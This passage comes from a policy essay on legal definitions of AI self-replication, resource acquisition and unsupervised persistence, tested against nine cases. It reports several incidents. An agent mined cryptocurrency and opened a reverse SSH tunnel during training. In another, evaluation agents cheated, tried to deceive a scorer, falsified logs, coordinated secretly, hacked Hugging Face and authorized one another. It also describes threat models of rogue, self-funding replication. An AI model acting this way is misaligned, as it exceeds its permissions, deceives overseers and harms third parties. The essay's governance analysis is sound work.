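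Nobody seems to have measured m or e for deployed systems, so these numbers are illustrative. Finding 60% of the copies per generation may be optimistic, since a generation could take an hour and organizations often take days to notice an intruder. But an escaped copy may rarely find another machine that can run it, which would keep m low even if nobody intervened.

If a test requires control of every copy and is taken literally, an operator with a steady five uncontrolled copies would always be breaking the law. This might be right if the copies are dangerous, but it gives an operator that loses one copy a strong reason to hide it. A better rule might require operators to report and remove each uncontrolled copy, and forbid them to expand the authorized population until they have fixed whatever let it out. If m and e stay the same, doubling the authorized population, A, eventually doubles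 the number of uncontrolled copies, U.

### Nobody can recall an open-weight model

The main objection to the control test is that once people have downloaded a model's published weights, its developer can't find or stop their copies. Requiring the developer to be able to stop every copy would therefore ban publishing weights altogether, but counting only the copies under the developer's control would exempt the ones that are hardest to stop.

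Both bills are closer to the loose version. Under SB 1047, a developer could have published its weights, switched off its own servers and met the definition of a full shutdown. Other parts of the bill did require the developer to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause a catastrophe. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters pointed to an advisory council the bill would create to support safe open-source development. The council could give useful advice, but neither it nor the developer could recall a model once its weights were public.

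The AI Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover a developer that only posts weights for download, because it applies to hosted services with large revenues. But it requires Homeland Security to consider how developers make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so the department might try to extend them to cover such developers.

The case for a strict test is that open-weight models are the ones that have spread in experiments, and no company can cut off access to a downloaded copy. Lieu has urged Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year because "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorized hacks, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But open-weight models are only months behind, so these hacks justify starting with closed models but not stopping there.

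Defenders of open weights can reply that nearly every downloaded copy is controlled by the person who runs it. A strict test would also keep open-weight models from outside researchers, who have learned much of what they know about self-replication by experimenting on them. If one company can switch off a model everywhere, one government can order it to do so. Customers who depended on Fable 5 lost it in an evening because of an order about foreign nationals, whereas people running an open-weight model on their own machines would have kept working.

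A replication ban can avoid much of this conflict by putting the duty on operators. Whoever runs a system, open or closed, would have to be able to list and stop the copies the system itself starts. The home user would comply by closing the program. A company that runs an agent on an open-weight model would have to keep the same records as one that uses a closed model. The developer wouldn't break the ban by publishing weights, because a person posting a file isn't an AI system copying itself.

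This version has a serious weakness. If an open-weight model turns out to be unusually good at spreading, no single party can withdraw it, and criminals who run it anonymously won't keep an inventory. The ban would still make their conduct illegal, and cloud companies could stop some of the copies. But the best time to deal with such a model is before its release, because a shutdown rule can't do so adequately afterwards. Legislators who worry about this should therefore require tests of a model's ability to self-replicate before anyone publishes its weights.

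### The nine cases

In the table, the developer version requires a model's developer to be able to stop every copy of the model, wherever it runs. The operator version requires whoever runs a system to be able to list and stop everything the system has started.

| Case | Who could stop the copies | Developer version | Operator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The operator, through its scheduling software | Allowed, if the weights are closed | Allowed |
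| Backup | Nothing is running, and the operator holds the keys | Allowed, if the weights are closed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | The operator, by ending the sessions | Allowed, if the weights are closed | Allowed |
| Download | The user | Banned | Allowed |
| Rented server | The operator, if it knows about the server and can get into the account | Banned, since the model is open | Allowed only if the server is on the operator's list |
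| Forgotten agent | The owner, after finding it | Allowed, if it depends on a closed model's hosted service | Banned, since the owner can't list it |
| Trained successor | The operator, if the new model runs on known machines | Unclear, since it may not count as a copy | Allowed if the operator can list and stop it |
| Deliberate release | Usually nobody | Banned | Banned, unless the person can still stop every copy |
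| Escaped copy | Nobody, until someone finds it | Banned | Banned |

Unlike the developer version, the operator version handles the download correctly, which is a strong reason to prefer it. Its rule for the rented server is also sensible. The operator doesn't need to approve the server in advance, but the agent must report it and give the operator a way to switch it off.

The forgotten agent fails this test because it is missing from its owner's inventory, even though the owner may have every password needed to stop it. A yearly drill would probably find it, and the owner could then comply within minutes.

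The control test works badly when someone deliberately releases a system with a reliable off-switch. Someone could release a worm onto thousands of strangers' computers, keep a complete list of them and build in a command that stops every copy. Guan and colleagues' worm, with its shared pool of GPUs, came close to this in the main runs. The control test would allow such a worm, though the computers' owners would surely object. A ban therefore still needs to require the owners' permission, as the authorization test does, however good the operator's control is.

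## Is acquiring resources and adapting the dangerous part?

Every running copy needs a machine, and in an ordinary service the operator pays for it. If the operator stops paying, the cloud company eventually shuts the copy down. Some researchers therefore consider copying a file the easy part of self-replication. They see the danger in a system that can earn or seize computing power, spread to new machines, and work around attempts to block it. A ban based on this view would allow most copying and focus on how copies get the resources to run.

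### From ARA to rogue replication

The usual name for this set of abilities is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR, proposed the term in 2023. According to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

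- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from online crime
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power
- set up its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when an approach isn't working and switch to another

Only one of the four items involves copying, and none involves escaping from the developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted the definition to cover models whose weights had leaked or been stolen, which have nothing to escape from. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, so the definition is also useful to a legislator worried about a deliberate release.

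The researchers tested four agents built on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. They gave the agents 12 tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself, and the agents completed only the easiest. One agent was told to get a particular student's password with a fake email, but it researched a different person with the same name. Another task was to set up an open model on a rented server, which agents in the 2026 replication experiments did regularly.

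Kinniment and colleagues were mainly worried about the number of copies. A developer can estimate the harm one copy might do in a week, but if a system can multiply outside human control, the estimate has to cover years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend money on making more copies or training better successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

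METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) described how AI agents might come to multiply on their own. In this scenario, the weights of a capable model first get out of its developer's control, through theft, a leak, open publication or escape. Agents running on them then make money, buy or steal hardware, and multiply. They spread over many hidden groups of machines so that the authorities can't shut them all down, and they become numerous enough to do great harm. METR found no decisive barrier to a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams, where criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get paid, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

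### How AI companies treat the ability now

The three largest Western developers all give autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) less prominence in their safety frameworks than they once did. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and relied on others, including thresholds for AI research and for reasoning that could undermine human control.

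OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a "research category", along with long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The company thinks abilities in these categories could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control, where a system that spreads by itself would naturally fit.

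Anthropic has gone furthest. When it downgraded its ARA threshold to a checkpoint in 2024, it explained that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify stricter safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A self-replicating system would matter under this policy mainly if it also reached one of those thresholds.

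In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, and considers this approach especially doomed for autonomous replication. That is a good argument for companies to keep testing, but it helps legislators less because a criminal law has to describe what it forbids.

The companies' decisions are also weaker evidence against a ban than they may appear. Anthropic decided that the ability to earn money and rent servers doesn't by itself require its stricter safeguards. It didn't decide that an agent should be free to do these things without anyone's knowledge, and this October its researchers warned about self-replication on household devices.

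### When does an agent pay for itself?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the conditions under which an agent could keep itself running. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, is among the authors. An agent funds itself if its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

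Qu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, costs about $1 an hour to run as an agent. They also cite a separate case in which a man reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with those costs and earnings, running nonstop, would spend about $168 a week and have about $32 left.

Suppose each copy saves until it can cover a new copy's first week of costs ($168), and every new copy earns as much as the first. The table shows what happens to a single agent at four levels of earnings.

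| Earnings per hour | Surplus per week | Time to fund one copy | Copies after 21 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0 | Never | 1 |
| $1.19 | $32 | 5.25 weeks | 16 |
| $1.50 | $84 | 2 weeks | 1,024 |
| $2.00 | $168 | 1 week | 2,097,152 |

The last figure is absurd, because two million agents couldn't all find paid work of the same kind. They would compete with each other, and earnings would fall until the surplus disappeared. But the table shows how sharply growth depends on a few cents an hour. At $1.19 an hour, another 20 cents an hour for tools, fees and failed attempts would leave the agent unable to cover its costs.

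The $1 also pays for another company to run the model, and that company can close the account. To have its own hardware, an agent might rent a machine with eight GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, this would cost $4,032 a week, as much as 21 of the blogging agents earn. One machine can handle far more than 21 sessions, so running the agents seems much easier than finding readers for their 42,000 new blog posts a week.

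At $1 an hour, an agent costs $8,760 a year, so $200 million from email scams would keep about 23,000 agents running for a year. A million agents would cost nearly $9 billion a year. The upper end of METR's range therefore requires much cheaper agents, agents that each do the work of many people, or stolen hardware.

Qu and colleagues add that a surplus leads to growth only if new copies start faster than platforms and authorities take old ones down. The blogging agent needs 5.25 weeks to fund a successor, so its population would shrink if copies lasted less than that on average. Many websites use identity checks to find and ban automated accounts, and thieves can steal an agent's money by planting instructions to transfer it. Qu and colleagues cite tests in which agents earned more than they cost, but most such tests consist of single tasks rather than months of work in a changing market.

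All of this applies only to agents that pay for the machines they run on. An agent on a stolen machine pays no rent, so it can break even without earning anything.

### An agent that used GPUs for its own ends

In the best-documented case of an agent taking computing power for a purpose nobody gave it, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

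According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report on ROME, the researchers first suspected that a wrong setting or an outside attacker had caused the violations. When the violations kept recurring, they compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that lets an outside computer in past the firewall. The tasks neither asked for nor required these actions.

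Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider public in March. The headline goes too far, because the researchers describe mining and a tunnel but no copy of the model outside their servers. There is good evidence that the agent did the mining, since two independent sets of records agree, but its reason is less clear. The researchers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, meaning that it served some other goal, but they don't identify one that the coins would have helped with.

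The ROME case doesn't fit well with any definition that treats replication and resource acquisition as one thing. The agent diverted valuable GPUs to mining without copying itself, so a replication ban wouldn't apply to it, and probably shouldn't. Alibaba could deal with the mining as an ordinary misuse of its servers. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run more copies of itself, the harm to Alibaba would have been similar at first, but stopping the agent could have become much harder.

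### Agents with their own wallets

Some developers deliberately build agents that earn money to cover their own running costs. These agents mostly use cryptocurrency, because banks check their customers' identities, while any person or program with the right cryptographic key can spend from a crypto wallet. Truth Terminal, an early example, is a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet. The Spore.fun project lets agents reproduce and compete with each other. Qu and colleagues note that most of these agents have a single source of income, usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, so one change in a platform's rules could leave them without income.

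Sigil, who created a project called Automaton, describes it as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay. Sigil has also been buying servers for a service called Conway Cloud. Whoever runs that service can switch off an agent that rents servers there, even if the agent has no operator.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a way for AI agents to rent computing power without going through a cloud company. GPU owners would list their hardware and prices on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Agents would bid for computing time from their own wallets, and software would handle the contract and payment. An agent that sold its services for cryptocurrency could then maintain itself "without human financial intermediation".

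Qu and colleagues divide the path to this point into four levels. At the first, a sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing an account. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can start copies elsewhere, and at the fourth, it also changes its methods when platforms try to stop it. Legislators could usefully place a ban between the second and third levels, because one company can still end a second-level agent, even a rich one.

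Who holds the money also matters. A developer who shares one wallet with all the copies can cut off their funds by emptying it, but loses that control if each copy has its own. Qu and colleagues expect that developers, who want to make money, will begin with shared wallets or a kind of tax on each copy's profits. But they also think some people will release fully independent agents as an experiment. The forum essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents will inevitably become profitable, since AI companies are spending billions on agents that can do any job on a computer. Even if this is right, a profitable agent will replicate only if somebody tells it to or it has some tendency to do so, and most owners would presumably prefer to keep the profit.

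### Companies that copy themselves

An agent that runs a company could also copy the company. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an argument that software in control of a legal entity could form another one in as little as an hour, for as little as $70. If there were copies in three jurisdictions, one court could dissolve the first and another could seize the second's assets without affecting the third.

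Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute have developed this argument for what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their imagined scenario, in which thousands of M-corps are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the US or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group goes to court, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. Nobody can go to prison, so an M-corp can break any rule when the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

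This is a good argument against companies without people, but it doesn't depend much on self-replicating AI. The assets move from one registered company to another, and a single session of one model could run all the companies, so a ban on copying weights or starting agents wouldn't cover these transfers. Ordinary criminals also use chains of shell companies, but a prosecutor who traces the chain to its end usually finds a person.

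A draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a category of non-human corporation. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the Argentine bill is less radical than it sounds, because it still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

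*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies called "A-corps" as part of the solution. Each would represent a group of AI agents, whether a single instance or several models working together, so that a victim could sue the company and trace it to a human owner. Courts could then deal with a company that lasts even as individual AI sessions start and end. But the owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had invested, so an agent with $500 in its company could do a million dollars' worth of damage. The paper partly addresses this by keeping people liable if they negligently or intentionally created the harmful system.

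Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, and a registry that links each agent to a human supervisor. They admit they don't know how to stop people from renting out their names. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help even if the named person had no money. They also want courts to be able to freeze an agent's funds. That may be difficult, since they say nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the network level.

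Existing law handles agents with owners better than agents without them. In California, developers and users can no longer argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) makes a similar distinction about the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim knew which company to hold responsible.

### Where to draw the line

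Legitimate agents buy computing power too, so a ban on acquiring it needs a threshold. The simplest would be an amount, such as $1,000 a week. The blogging agent, at $168 a week, would stay far below this. So would each of its descendants, even if 1,024 of them together spent $172,000 a week. To catch them, the law would have to add up the spending of all related copies, which requires the same record of launches as the control test. The threshold might also catch a company's programming agent that spends $1,000 in an afternoon with its operator's approval.

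The amount of computing power a system acquires is an even worse measure of danger when the system steals it. Zhou and Freeman's two million hijacked devices have roughly the computing power of 40 high-end GPUs, which anyone could rent for $120 an hour at $3 per GPU. A slow replicator on idle devices could hijack devices in two million homes while using less computing power than many small companies do.

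The source of the money is more informative. An operator's budget limits how far copies can spread, but an agent that funds itself from its own earnings has no such limit. However, a ban on self-funding would also cover a harmless AI shop assistant that pays for its hosting out of sales, and it would miss a worm funded by a wealthy sponsor. It makes more sense to ban the use of stolen resources outright and treat earned money as a reason for closer supervision.

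The best threshold is probably whether an agent has an accountable operator. An agent could obtain computing power, money or accounts for running copies only within limits set by an identified operator, who is liable for what the copies do and can cut off their funds. The shop assistant would be allowed if its operator can empty its wallet. An agent that keeps its earnings where no responsible person can reach them would violate the ban as soon as it used them to run a copy. To discourage people from posing as operators of agents they don't control, the law could require proof of control instead of a signature, and a bond that grows with the number of copies.

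This rule applies to what a system does, whereas ARA is an ability. A ban on the ability would cover a system that had never copied anything. It would also be hard to apply, because Kinniment and colleagues warn that tests of particular agents don't set an upper limit on what the same model could do with better tools or further training. And if the nine cases all involved the same capable model, a law based on the model's abilities would treat the backup and the escaped copy the same way.

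The full ARA definition is also too narrow for a ban because it requires all four abilities. The Toronto team's worm took over most of a network without earning any money, so a law that copied the definition word for word might not cover it.

### The nine cases

The broad version in the table bans any system that obtains additional computing power by its own decision. The narrow version bans this unless an accountable operator has set limits for the system and can cut off the funds.

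| Case | Where the resources come from | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | Machines the operator already controls | Allowed | Allowed |
| Backup | Storage the operator pays for | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | The operator's account | Unclear, since each new session uses more computing power | Allowed |
| Download | The user's own computer | Allowed | Allowed |
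| Rented server | The operator's budget | Banned | Allowed within the budget |
| Forgotten agent | The owner's account, which still pays the bills | Allowed, since it obtains nothing new | Allowed |
| Trained successor | Usually the operator's machines | Unclear | Allowed if it stays within the operator's limits |
| Deliberate release | Money the agent earns, and perhaps machines it seizes | Banned | Banned, unless the person answers for every copy and can cut off the money |
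| Escaped copy | A machine outside the developer's control | Banned | Banned |

The strict authorization test would require the agent to ask before renting the server, but the narrow version would not. The difference is small in practice, because an operator who sets a budget can easily state whether it covers servers.

It also covers an honest release with practically no limits, which the strict authorization test might allow, once the owner can no longer access the agent's earnings.

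Both versions would allow the forgotten agent. It uses only what its owner is already paying for, and it could run for years on a bill too small for anyone to question.

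## When does an agent that keeps running count as unsupervised?

The forgotten agent's only fault is that it keeps running after its task ends. For example, a shop owner might set up an agent to check a supplier's prices every morning during a two-month sale and reorder whatever runs low. If the agent is still placing orders a year later, it has outlasted its task without copying itself.

An agent persists unsupervised when it overruns like this and no responsible person is both watching it and able to stop it. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent that overruns while its owner watches mostly wastes money, and one that works alone on a current task may be doing what its owner wants.

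Most long-lived agents run as a series of sessions, which software starts with the same instructions and notes each time. If every session counts as a copy, an agent that restarts daily makes 365 copies a year, though only one exists at a time. A replication ban can reasonably ignore these restarts because the number of agents never grows. They matter for persistence because stopping one session doesn't prevent the software from starting the next.

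### Four meanings of "unsupervised"

People call an agent unsupervised in at least four situations, and only some of them justify a ban.

| What is missing | Example | Enough for a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who approves each step | A programming agent that works through the night | No |
| Anyone who reads the logs | A scheduled agent whose reports nobody opens | No, if software raises the alarm |
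| Anyone who knows the agent is running | The forgotten agent | Yes, once its task is over |
| Anyone who could stop the agent | The escaped copy | Yes |

A ban on agents that work without step-by-step approval would cover much of the existing market. Many people already leave programming agents to work alone, and scheduled jobs may run overnight, when people don't want to be woken to approve each step.

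People often can't read all the logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents can also falsify logs, as they did with the record of a command in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. A law should therefore let software read the logs if agents can't alter them and the software alerts a person who can stop the agent.

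An agent should count as supervised only if a responsible person knows it is running and can stop it. The owner of a forgotten agent could stop it but doesn't know it is running, while someone who deliberately releases an agent usually knows about it but can't stop it.

### How an agent keeps going

OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent that its owner talks to through messaging apps, is one of the long-running assistants that became popular in early 2026. These assistants keep their identity, memory and access to tools from one session to the next, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains.

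The simplest way to keep an agent running is to put it on a schedule. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* explains that the software saves scheduled jobs to disk, so a restart doesn't erase them. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes an earlier design in which the agent also ran every 30 minutes by default, day and night (about 17,500 times a year), to check whether anything needed attention. The agent sent the results to nobody unless the owner chose a recipient.

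Stopping these checks could be confusing. They stopped if the owner emptied the agent's checklist file, but if the owner deleted the file, the agent still ran and the model decided what to do. OpenClaw's current guide, *Automation*, says the checks are now ordinary scheduled jobs, which the owner can edit or delete.

Programs that an agent starts in the background can keep running after the session ends. OpenClaw tries to close such programs when a scheduled run ends, and it deletes one-off jobs once they succeed (OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*).

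Stored notes let a new session continue the old one's work. An OpenClaw agent's owner can also write "standing orders", which the software inserts into every session. These give the agent "permanent operating authority" for the kinds of work they describe. This is convenient for someone who wants a report every Monday, but it gives the agent permission with no expiry date.

To keep running, an agent also needs valid keys and an account that can still pay, whether its owner's or its own. OpenAI reports that during the July incident its agents obtained access passes valid for a year. An owner who deletes the schedule but leaves a background program and a valid key may have stopped only part of the agent's work.

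### Always-on agents and abandoned ones

Within weeks of OpenClaw's release, developers had made similar agents, including PicoClaw for small devices and IronClaw for people more worried about security. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Run an Always-On OpenClaw Agent* (2026) promotes NemoClaw, which keeps an agent running in the background. The owner sends the agent messages through Telegram and approves its network connections separately. Such an agent doesn't need approval for each step, but a person knows about it and can reach it from a phone.

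Nobody seems to have counted abandoned agents. The closest figures are for OpenClaw installations that strangers can reach over the internet. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 of these and judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that they were spread across 76 countries and that a large proportion ran outdated software. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* adds that many still used the project's earlier names.

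This is evidence of neglect but not of abandonment. Many people put off updates on computers they use every day, and an agent that updates itself might have no owner left. It would be more useful to know when a person last used each agent. OpenClaw already tracks this to decide when an idle session expires. In the *Heartbeat* design, it goes by the last message from a real user and ignores the agent's own periodic checks. A survey of abandoned agents could use the same measure.

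Neglected agents are also easier for strangers to take over. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breaches. Cloud companies could warn many of the owners, since 45% of the exposed agents are on Alibaba Cloud alone, according to BeyondMachines. But nobody can warn the owners of agents on home computers in this way.

### Permission that expires

A workable test for persistence would require every long-running agent to have four things:

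- a stated task
- an end date, which only a person can extend
- a named person or organization responsible for it
- an automatic stop if nobody renews the permission in time

An agent would count as unsupervised if it lacked any of these or ran past its end date. The duty would fall on whoever starts the agent. A prosecutor would only have to prove that the agent had no working end date, not what the owner remembered or whether anyone had looked at the logs. Software developers could make compliance easy by supplying a default end date during setup. Some owners of open-source agents would remove it, but most people leave default settings alone.

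The agent must not be able to change its automatic stop. OpenClaw's owners can ask the agent to rewrite its own checklist, so an end date kept in the same folder would offer little protection. The scheduler is a better model because OpenClaw can let a scheduled run look up its own job without giving it broader power to change the schedule. When the end date passes, the software should end the agent's sessions, scheduled jobs and background programs and cancel its keys. It can keep the agent's notes so that an owner who was on holiday can start the agent again.

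The length of the permission is a compromise between stopping lost agents soon and limiting the work of renewal. Suppose someone owns ten agents and loses track of one at a random point in its renewal period. The table shows how long that agent would keep running and how much work the renewals would take.

| Renewal period | Renewals per year for ten agents | Average time until the lost agent stops | Longest time |
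|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 521 | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 122 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 41 | 45 days | 90 days |
| 1 year | 10 | 6 months | 1 year |

An owner who faces 521 renewals a year will soon approve them without checking them, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests, and might then renew the lost agent along with the rest. Ninety days seems a reasonable default renewal period for a personal agent, with a shorter period for one that can spend large sums. Each renewal request should state what the agent has done, what it has cost and when a person last used it. The law would also need to set a maximum period.

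### Monitoring, absent owners and renewal by other agents

Some useful tasks have no natural end. An agent that watches a river for signs of flooding should keep watching for as long as people live beside the river, and stopping it could do far more harm than letting it run past its permitted time. The task can be open-ended as long as the agent's permission to run expires unless someone renews it. The operator could name a deputy who can also renew the permission, and have a simple alarm program take over if neither of them responds. For critical services, a law could add a grace period in which the agent may still watch and raise alarms but do nothing else.

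When an owner dies, the agent may keep running until the bank closes the owner's account, and the family may not know it exists. A 90-day limit would stop it unless someone renewed it. If the agent was doing something valuable, such as managing bookings for a holiday home, the executor could renew it and become responsible for it.

Bankruptcy is harder because creditors may especially want a failed company's agents to keep running. Whoever takes control of the company's assets should have to accept responsibility for each agent by name or let it stop. That person would need a list of the agents on the first day, which is another reason to keep the inventory that the control test requires.

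An owner could also tell one agent to renew all the others. Two agents could then keep extending each other's permission forever, and the record of renewals would be complete even though no person was in charge. To prevent this, renewal should require something that agents can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the owner's phone, though agents could still prepare the summary and send the reminders. A careless owner might approve without reading the summary, but the fingerprint would still show that the owner is alive and has at least been reminded that the agent exists.

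### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the best available test of these definitions because it involved long-running agents at a company that had strong reasons to monitor them. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software in a specified way. OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation.

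METR found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Many hoped to learn more about the program from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version didn't check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

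A stated task needs an end date as well. A rule that let each agent run until it finished its task would have set no limit here, because an agent with an impossible task never finishes.

Whether these agents were unsupervised depends on what "unsupervised" means. Nobody approved their steps, and OpenAI didn't run these evaluations with its usual monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the company knew the agents were running, because its own researchers had launched them, and it could stop them.

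OpenAI's staff had also seen some of this activity. In late May, during earlier work, a team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, OpenAI reports, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board.

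Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI began stopping the active runs on 19 July, about five and a half hours after another alert. By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### Did the agents copy themselves or run for too long?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents taking credentials, code and datasets, but no agent copying a model's weights. METR's main findings don't mention any such copying either. There is therefore no public evidence that it happened, though neither organization explicitly rules it out. The agents had little need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already launched thousands of them.

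There is also no clear evidence that any single agent outlasted its allotted run. Some had budgets for many days of work, and each shut down after submitting its answer. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended them.

The agents' work continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents left scripts to send information to the board after the agents themselves had shut down. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents built on a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

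An end date for each session would have done little about this, since every session could end on time while the next one continued the project. The date should apply to the whole activity. Once that date passes, the operator should remove or lock away any notes, scripts and keys that a later agent could use.

OpenAI also had trouble confirming that the research model had stopped. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything that used this family of models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which was getting little use. A private owner could easily lose track of an agent for a year, given that a leading AI company overlooked a model for six days while searching for it.

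### Which definitions would have covered the incident?

| Definition | Would it have covered the incident? |
|---|---|
| Self-replication | No, since OpenAI launched the agents |
| Copying without authorization | No, since OpenAI had authorized the agents, though not what they did |
| Failure to list and stop everything | Partly, since the shutdown missed one version of the model |
| Acquiring computing power without permission | Yes, unless the ban covers only power used to run copies |
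| Running past an end date | Apparently not |
| Running outside a stated task | Yes |

A replication ban would therefore have missed one of the most serious AI incidents so far. That may be acceptable, because laws against hacking already cover break-ins. But if the permission to run had covered only the stated task, a persistence rule could have required OpenAI to act before the break-in.

A rule against agents leaving their assigned task would be too strict if taken literally. It would cover a programming agent that fixes a second bug on its way to the first, and nobody would want to prosecute that agent's operator. A duty to pause would be better. When an operator learns that its agents are getting around security controls or secretly working together, it should have to stop them unless a responsible person quickly establishes that they can safely continue.

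OpenAI has adopted something similar to renewable permission, but over minutes instead of months. After the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software to end evaluations when the people alerted don't respond.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight. The June alert also reached people, and they let the run continue, so a rule about what staff must do after an alert seems at least as important as better monitors.

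The incident also supports the rule against renewal by other agents. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead. Agents sometimes restrained each other, and once vetoed a plan to email a stranger because they considered it manipulative. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

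### The nine cases

The step-by-step version in the table bans any agent that acts without a person approving each step. The renewal version requires a stated task, a renewable end date, a named responsible party and an automatic stop.

| Case | What limits its running time | Step-by-step version | Renewal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The operator's settings and demand | Allowed, since it isn't an agent | Allowed, since it isn't an agent |
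| Backup | Nothing is running | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | The end of the task | Banned | Allowed until the end date |
| Download | The user closes the program | Allowed if the user approves each step | Allowed, with an end date if it runs as an always-on agent |
| Rented server | The budget | Banned | Allowed if the server stops when the permission ends |
| Forgotten agent | Nothing, while the bills get paid | Banned | Banned |
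| Trained successor | Whatever the operator has set | Banned if it acts by itself | Allowed if the operator's end date covers it |
| Deliberate release | Usually nothing | Banned | Banned, unless a person keeps renewing it and the stop works on every copy |
| Escaped copy | Nothing | Banned | Banned |

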